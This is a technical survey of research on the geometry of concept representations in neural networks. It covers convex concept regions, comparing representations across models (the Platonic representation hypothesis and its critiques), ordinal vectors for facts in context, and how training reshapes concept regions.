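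Under this account, steering should have a limit. If "rabbit" is a landmark at (3, 0) and an activation is at (1, 0), adding (2, 0) brings the activation to the landmark, and adding more moves it past the landmark and out of the region. If "rabbit" were a direction, the activation's value along it would keep rising as more was added. Fel and colleagues note that the effect of steering often levels off or reverses at high strength, though large additions could also disrupt a model for other reasons.

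They offer three preliminary tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

1. Straight lines between activations left the area where real activations lie, while paths through close neighbours stayed in it.
2. Mixtures of about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did.
3. Groups of landmarks tended to be active together.

The first result is ambiguous. A sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points should stay inside it. The hypothesis allows exceptions because only a few regions contribute to each patch, but a curved surface would also produce this result. The second test favors the landmarks because they are chosen for one image, while the dictionary has to work for all images.

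Even if the hypothesis is right, the final activations alone do not determine the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. The hexagon alone therefore does not show whether the model has three concepts with two landmarks each or two concepts with three landmarks each. Fel and colleagues suggest using the outputs of individual heads to distinguish such cases.

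### Concepts as sets of examples

Researchers usually name a feature of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the examples that activate it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make this the definition: a concept is a set of data points, and learning it means matching that set. They distinguish three degrees of success:

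- Detection: the features fire on every example of the concept, and perhaps on other things.
- Separation: they all fire together on every example of the concept, and on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation: their joint region also fits the concept closely in the rest of the space, where there may be no data.

A feature with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features all fire is convex. Together they can separate a concept only if some convex region contains its examples and excludes everything else. Suppose a concept has examples at 0 and 4 on a line, and something else is at 2. Any convex region that contains 0 and 4 also contains 2, so no number of features can separate the concept. When a cluster in a plane has other clusters all around it, one feature cannot isolate it but several can. In a trained autoencoder, the F1 score for such a cluster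 rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven. Describing a concept as a single direction does not show when it needs several boundaries or cannot be separated at all.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, using the first-letter task in which Chanin and colleagues had found absorption. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. This feature matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and most features were closer to representing "this letter near the start". The tokens that begin with "st" are a subset of those that begin with "s", but the features preserved this strict nesting in only 0.8% of pairs.

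Conversely, a convex region that a network learns may not correspond to any human concept, and a hierarchy among such regions may come from the network rather than the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial clusters with no hierarchy among them, the regions of some clusters still contained the regions of others, as a category contains its subcategories.

### Separate domains and named dimensions

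There is some evidence that neural networks capture order along a scale, rough distances within a domain, and approximate convexity. There is much less evidence for the theory's named dimensions and separate domains, which would make a space easy to interpret.

Even human judgements do not fit neatly into Gärdenfors's dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for 66 dimensions behind people's similarity judgements of objects. Some mix domains, such as "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated". White, red, black and orange each have their own dimension instead of sharing dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. The fitting method Du and colleagues used may be partly responsible. It allows no negative values and favours zeros, which encourages a separate dimension for each colour, much as a sparse autoencoder gives each weekday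 its own vector.

Domains in language models also affect one another. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) studied analogies between distant domains, including words for the states of water. Models arranged the words in each domain so that the domains shared relational patterns, even without explicit links between them. Gupta and colleagues found that the features for the hour and the day of the week were nearly at right angles in Llama, but this is weak evidence for separate domains because chance alone would produce such an angle.

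Gärdenfors's city-block rule for combining domains fits neural networks poorly. If a model represents colour and size at right angles, two activations that differ by 3 in colour and 4 in size are 5 apart by Pythagoras's theorem, not the 7 that the city-block rule gives. To judge similarity as Gärdenfors proposed, the model's later layers would have to measure the difference in each domain separately and then add the results.

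## The same concepts in other models and other contexts

Abdou and colleagues compared similarities rather than coordinates, which let them relate a language model's representations of colour names to human colour perception. Researchers can compare two networks in the same way, or one network before and after its context changes. The relations among concepts may stay the same even if every direction has changed.

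### Rotations, stretches and tables of similarities

Suppose network A represents "cat", "dog" and "car" with the vectors below. Network B has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, and network C has them stretched threefold along the second axis.

| | Network A | Network B (rotated) | Network C (stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 1.8) |
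| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Cosine of cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Cosine of dog and car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| Cosine of cat and car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every coordinate differs between A and B, and B's vector for "cat" is A's vector for "car", so someone who matched directions across the two networks would confuse cats with cars. The cosines between concepts are identical, though, because a rotation doesn't change angles. Two networks that start training from different random numbers could easily end up rotated relative to each other, since the next layer can undo the rotation and produce the same output. If the networks have different numbers of dimensions, their directions can't be compared directly, but three concepts still give three cosines in each network.

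Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares such tables:

1. Give both systems the same inputs and record their activations.
2. Within each system, calculate the similarity of every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities.

The systems can be two networks, or a network and a brain. The correlation is 1 for A and B but only 0.67 for A and C, because the stretch turns "dog" away from "cat" and towards "car". Yet, as with the choice of inner product, the next layer can undo a stretch as easily as a rotation, so A and C can produce exactly the same outputs. Two networks will share a table of cosines only if training keeps them from differing by a stretch.

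### Token vectors within a model family

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes from the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They calculated the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model, using the same 20,000 tokens, and correlated the resulting tables across models. Most models within a family had strongly correlated tables, despite their different numbers of dimensions. Fine-tuning a Llama model to follow instructions left its table almost unchanged.

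There were two exceptions, which nobody has explained. The Gemma 2 models had dissimilar tables. The larger Llama 3 models store separate input and unembedding vectors, and only the tables of unembedding vectors matched across sizes.

A match between whole tables could hide differences in detail, so they also tested each token's surroundings. They rebuilt every token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to one. If "Tuesday" is half "Monday" and half "Wednesday" in one model, the same weights should work in the other. Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the space doesn't change the weights. Most tokens had similar weights across models.

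For some tokens, the weights had a cosine of zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that these tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", are in the vocabulary but hardly ever in the training text, so their vectors are still close to their random starting values. If so, they are an accidental control, since tokens without training data have no shared neighbourhood. This also suggests that the tables of models in one family may share their geometry because they learned from similar word counts, as these models use the same tokenizer and probably much of the same text.

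The agreement has a practical use in transferring steering vectors between models. The researchers used 100,000 tokens to fit one linear map from the unembedding vectors of a smaller model to those of a larger one. Steering vectors made for the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, once passed through such a map, steered the 8-billion-parameter model on behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. This shows that the models' spaces correspond in a way that affects behaviour, but not that their angles agree. A linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so it would work just as well between networks A and C.

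### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that networks with different designs, objectives and kinds of data are all converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They define a representation by its kernel, the table of dot products between the vectors for all pairs of inputs, so their claim is about relations between inputs. They reason that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find those that can solve many.

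"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that performed badly. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

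The highest agreement was still low, at about 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses capture different information, which may keep representations from becoming identical. For example, a caption might not mention a car's colour.

### Does the convergence survive better controls?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can seem more similar to each other than smaller ones when they aren't. Both affect centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that compares two whole tables of dot products and equals 1 if one table is a uniformly scaled copy of the other.

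Wider models can score higher on CKA by chance, because CKA is above zero even for unrelated vectors and its chance level rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of comparisons.

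Their correction shuffles the pictures relative to the captions many times and repeats the whole analysis after each shuffle, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

Gröger and colleagues calibrate similarity scores with a threshold. Scores below it become zero and the rest are rescaled, so with a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

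Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. The tests used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's nearest neighbours might be only loosely related to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among up to 15 million pictures, and the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't automatically reduce agreement.

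In a collection of millions of pictures, a vision model given a photograph of a car can find another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption finds the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different pictures. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

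In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the dispute to some tests being stricter than others. If all distances match between two models, the neighbours must match too, but the reverse is false. For example, if three inputs are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model and at 1, 4 and 9 in another, their order is the same in both, but the distances are not proportional. Enlarging the collection of inputs while keeping the number of neighbours fixed also changes the test, because the neighbours being compared are then closer to each input.

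Different training objectives can provably give two networks the same nearest neighbours but different distances. In a simplified setting, two networks learn which inputs belong together, using two versions of contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of related inputs together. With enough data, if the first network places two inputs at squared distance D, the second places them at squared distance 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a fixed setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The order is the same, so each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, but the large distances are squeezed together.

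Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration really removes the evidence for global convergence. The chance level of CKA is

√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of inputs and PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of dimensions over which a layer's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with a ratio of 100 have a chance level of 0.10, and two with a ratio of 400 have one of 0.39. Calibrating the best score over all layers tends to subtract the highest chance level found in any pair of layers, even if the best match was elsewhere. Suppose that the best score rises from 0.50 to 0.60 between a small and a large model, while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.44 to 0.33.

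Something like this happened in the first LLaMA family, where calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the scores at fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its sign. The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is therefore good at a coarse scale, but it remains unclear whether larger models also agree more on global distances.

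### Identifying a neuron from its relations

If networks share enough relations between concepts, a concept's position relative to the others should identify it. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig hid which neuron stood for which digit and kept only the cosines between the neurons' incoming weights.

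In network A, for example, each of the three words has a different pair of cosines with the other two: 0.8 and 0 for "cat", 0.8 and 0.6 for "dog", and 0.6 and 0 for "car". Anyone who knows these pairs can label the three vectors in network B, even though no coordinate matches. This would not work with only two words, because both would have the same single cosine.

Lässig averaged the tables of five networks with known labels to make a reference, then tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning ten digits to the neurons of a new network and chose the best fit. The results depended heavily on training:

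| Training | Neurons identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 12% |
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |

The chance level is 10%. Dropout randomly switches off some hidden neurons at each training step. Reference networks also helped identify neurons in networks with hidden layers of different sizes, so the pattern doesn't depend on one architecture.

In a further test, a second network learned to identify the digit a neuron represents from the full table of cosines, and was correct for 75% of neurons in the dropout networks. Its accuracy dropped substantially when it received only the target neuron's cosines with the other nine, without the cosines among those nine. The missing cosines matter because the other nine neurons are also unlabelled, and their relations with one another help to establish which digits they represent.

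The experiment is a favourable case, with ten known concepts and many networks trained on the same task. Relations identify a neuron here only because labelled networks provide a reference. Someone who had never seen a labelled example could not tell that a pattern of cosines meant "seven". Dropout did not help everywhere. When Lässig estimated how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, the standard networks gave better results than the dropout networks, with an R² of 0.84 against 0.70.

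### How context moves a concept

The steering experiments showed that a direction for factuality can reverse during a conversation, so relations also need testing across contexts within a single model. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that focused on the word's category, sensory qualities, typical situations, associated feelings or general knowledge. They subtracted the word's activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in each of the others to measure how the context had changed it.

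The first principal component accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in these movements, so a single steering vector would miss most of the effect of changing the context.

The movements were also partly systematic. Words that are similar to many others in word2vec moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in the four models examined. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction of movement than abstract ones, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41. These associations are modest, accounting for at most about a sixth of the variation.

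A stronger test asked whether the pattern of movement carries over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by using its relations in another:

1. In the source model, calculate the cosine between the movement of the test word and the movements of other words.
2. In the target model, take the movements of those other words.
3. Average them, using the cosines from the source model as weights.

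In the source model, the movement of "knife" might have a cosine of 0.9 with that of "fork" and 0.1 with that of "joy". If the target model moves "fork" by (1, 0) and "joy" by (0, 1), the predicted movement of "knife" there is 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1). The prediction uses only the cosines from the source model, not its directions. Predictions from Qwen 2.5 for models in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families beat those made with shuffled weights or random vectors, which scored close to zero.

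In a comparison of 23 models from six families, a model's table of movements agreed more closely with that of the largest Qwen model when the model scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.78). The correlation with model size was weaker (0.31) and not significant. Better training data could explain both the higher scores and the agreement. Models also agreed more on the positions of the words themselves in the real prompts than in prompts with scrambled words, and they agreed more with one another than with word2vec or GloVe. Fixed word counts therefore don't fully explain the shared relations.

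A prompt can also replace a word's usual relations with new ones. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and others showed that examples in a prompt can rearrange the representations of words to match a new graph. If the examples repeatedly place "apple" next to "piano", the two can become neighbours despite their unrelated meanings. Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar setup when they steered Llama across an invented grid of words. Relations found with one set of prompts may therefore not hold with another.

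Smaller networks show more clearly how context can move an activation among fixed points. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from several biased dice, without labels showing which die produced each sequence. Each die had its own vector, and the activation was close to the average of these vectors, weighted by the probability of each die given the rolls so far. If two dice have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the rolls make the first die 75% likely, the activation lies near (0.5, 0). For dice absent from training, the networks used directions nearly at right angles to these vectors, if training had included enough different dice.

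### Facts addressed by order of mention

Some relations stay the same even when the content changes completely. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave language models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Changing the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats shifts the activation at the end of the prompt. Zhou found that this shift mainly represents a step from the first fact to the second, rather than from "Alice" to "Bob".

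Zhou averaged the shift over many lists to get an "ordinal vector". With new names, the shift still had a cosine of about 0.9 with this vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the facts in reverse order, the cosine was between −0.82 and −0.93. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about such cases, activations were at least 96% of the time closer to the pattern for the fact's position than to the pattern for the name's position.

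Zhou describes the activation for a question about fact p as

activation = context vector + address of fact p + error.

The context vector is the same for every question about a list, so subtracting one activation from another from the same list cancels it. The activations for two questions in each of two lists therefore form a parallelogram, as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" do in the ideal case. In some models, the error is not small. The addresses explain 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma, while the person's identity explains none.

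Zhou then added ordinal vectors to activations for new lists of four facts, with the question unchanged. If the question is about Petra, who eats buckwheat in the first fact, the step from the first fact to the second should make the model answer with whatever the second fact contains. The answers matched the intended fact in these shares of cases:

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
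| Random vector of the same length | 0.01% or less | 0.01% or less | 0.01% or less |
| The list's own activation for the intended question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row shows how well the intervention works with the right activation. Compared with that, the shared vector is nearly sufficient in Qwen but clearly incomplete in Llama. Vectors made from questions or from lists of names without the facts almost never worked. Later addresses lie closer together than the first ones, and the first fact is the easiest to reach. A researcher who examined only one list could have labelled this direction "Bob", and the label would have seemed correct until they tried a list in which Bob came first.

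### Concept regions during training

Training also changes representations, and the distinction between a concept's direction moving and its relations to other concepts changing applies here too. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) summarises the activations for a concept as a "capsule" with four properties: the central direction, the largest deviation from that direction, and the lengths of the shortest and longest activations. It fits a new capsule at each stage of training and compares it with an earlier one.

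Across models and concepts, capsules fitted to 50 examples contained 94.3% of 50 new ones. This figure is not very informative by itself, because a region can contain a concept's examples just by being large. A region that limited only length, not direction, contained 96.2%. For visual concepts, the capsules contained unrelated images almost as often as images of the concept. They separated groups of related words better.

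In three training runs, the capsules changed in different ways:

- Training the image–text model CLIP from scratch rotated the central directions in every layer examined. In the last layer, the largest deviation, measured as one minus the cosine, shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28.
- Reinforcement learning on questions about images changed Qwen2-VL mostly in its final layer, where the directions rotated by about 13 degrees.
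- Reinforcement learning on mathematics changed only a few concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The region for "minute" narrowed from 0.711 to 0.594 in one layer, while the model's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%.

The largest deviation depends on a single example, so one unusual sentence can widen a capsule. A rotated direction is also weak evidence that the relations between concepts have changed, because if all the directions rotate together, the angles between them stay the same, as between networks A and B. Comparing the angles between capsules at two stages would show whether the whole space rotated or the concepts moved relative to each other.

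### Same geometry, different computation

Two networks can have identical relations among their concepts and still produce different outputs. Suppose two copies of network A differ only in their last step, so that one outputs the first entry of the activation and the other outputs the second. For "cat", "dog" and "car", the first copy returns 1, 0.8 and 0, and the second returns 0, 0.6 and 1. Because the copies have identical activations, representational similarity analysis gives a perfect score of 1, even though "cat" gets the highest output from the first copy and the lowest from the second.

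Conversely, the cosines can change while the output stays the same. If we add a third neuron to network A that the next layer doesn't use, with the value 3 for "cat" and "car" and 0 for "dog", the cosine between "cat" and "car" rises from 0 to 0.9, and the cosine between "cat" and "dog" falls from 0.8 to 0.25.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input x by one matrix and then another:

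output = W₂W₁x.

In a two-layer linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q leaves the output unchanged but can stretch the hidden activations. The hidden layer can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels it. Braun and colleagues (not the Braun of the steering studies) derived formulas for every pair of matrices that solves a given task. As an illustration, they chose a solution in which the hidden activations for items in a hierarchy formed the outline of an elephant. The network still placed every item correctly in the hierarchy, although the similarities between the items' hidden activations were unrelated to it.

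The table of similarities is fixed if the network must also keep the sum of its squared weights as small as possible. Only rotations and reflections then remain free, and these preserve the table. For example, suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, and the weights must multiply to 1. The squares of 3 and 1/3 add up to 9.11, while the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2. The stretch in network C increases the sum in the same way.

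Robustness to random errors in the weights has a similar effect. The activations multiply any error in the second matrix, and the second matrix multiplies any error in the first, so both the activations and the second matrix have to be small for the network to be robust. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not determine the table, because in the ignored-neuron example both would stay the same however much the third neuron distorted the similarities.

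In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks drift among solutions to the same task. The similarity scores of unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Networks with small weights gave stable scores. But penalising weights led to different tables from penalising activations, so even constrained networks that computed the same function could score below 1.

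Nonlinear networks have some of the same freedom. The researchers trained a network with a ReLU on handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants. Its predicted digits for the training images did not change.

These examples prove what is possible but don't show what ordinary training does. Shi and colleagues address this question for a linear network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. Suppose the compressing layer has a single number, e, and the rebuilding layer has a single number, w, so the network needs ew = 1 to reproduce its input. Under idealised training in very small steps, e² − w² keeps its initial value. If it starts at 1.5, training ends with e² = 2 and w² = 0.5, however much data the network sees. With several dimensions, each can be stretched by a different amount, so two runs can end with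 different angles. Weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point and gives both runs the same table. When Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that did not meet the assumptions of their proofs, the results contradicted several predictions, so it is unclear how far this explains large models.

In Lässig's networks, standard training and dropout gave almost the same accuracy on digits, but only dropout made the relations among output neurons consistent enough to identify every neuron. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random, may have an effect similar to random errors in the weights. If so, shared geometry depends on how a network was trained as well as what it computes.

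*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that measured alignment may partly be spurious correlation, and that deciding what a network represents requires analyzing the tasks it uses the representation for. Zhou's ordinal vectors meet this requirement better than a similarity score does, because adding them changes which fact the model outputs. GPT-2's circle of weekdays does not meet it, because the model cannot use the circle to count forward.
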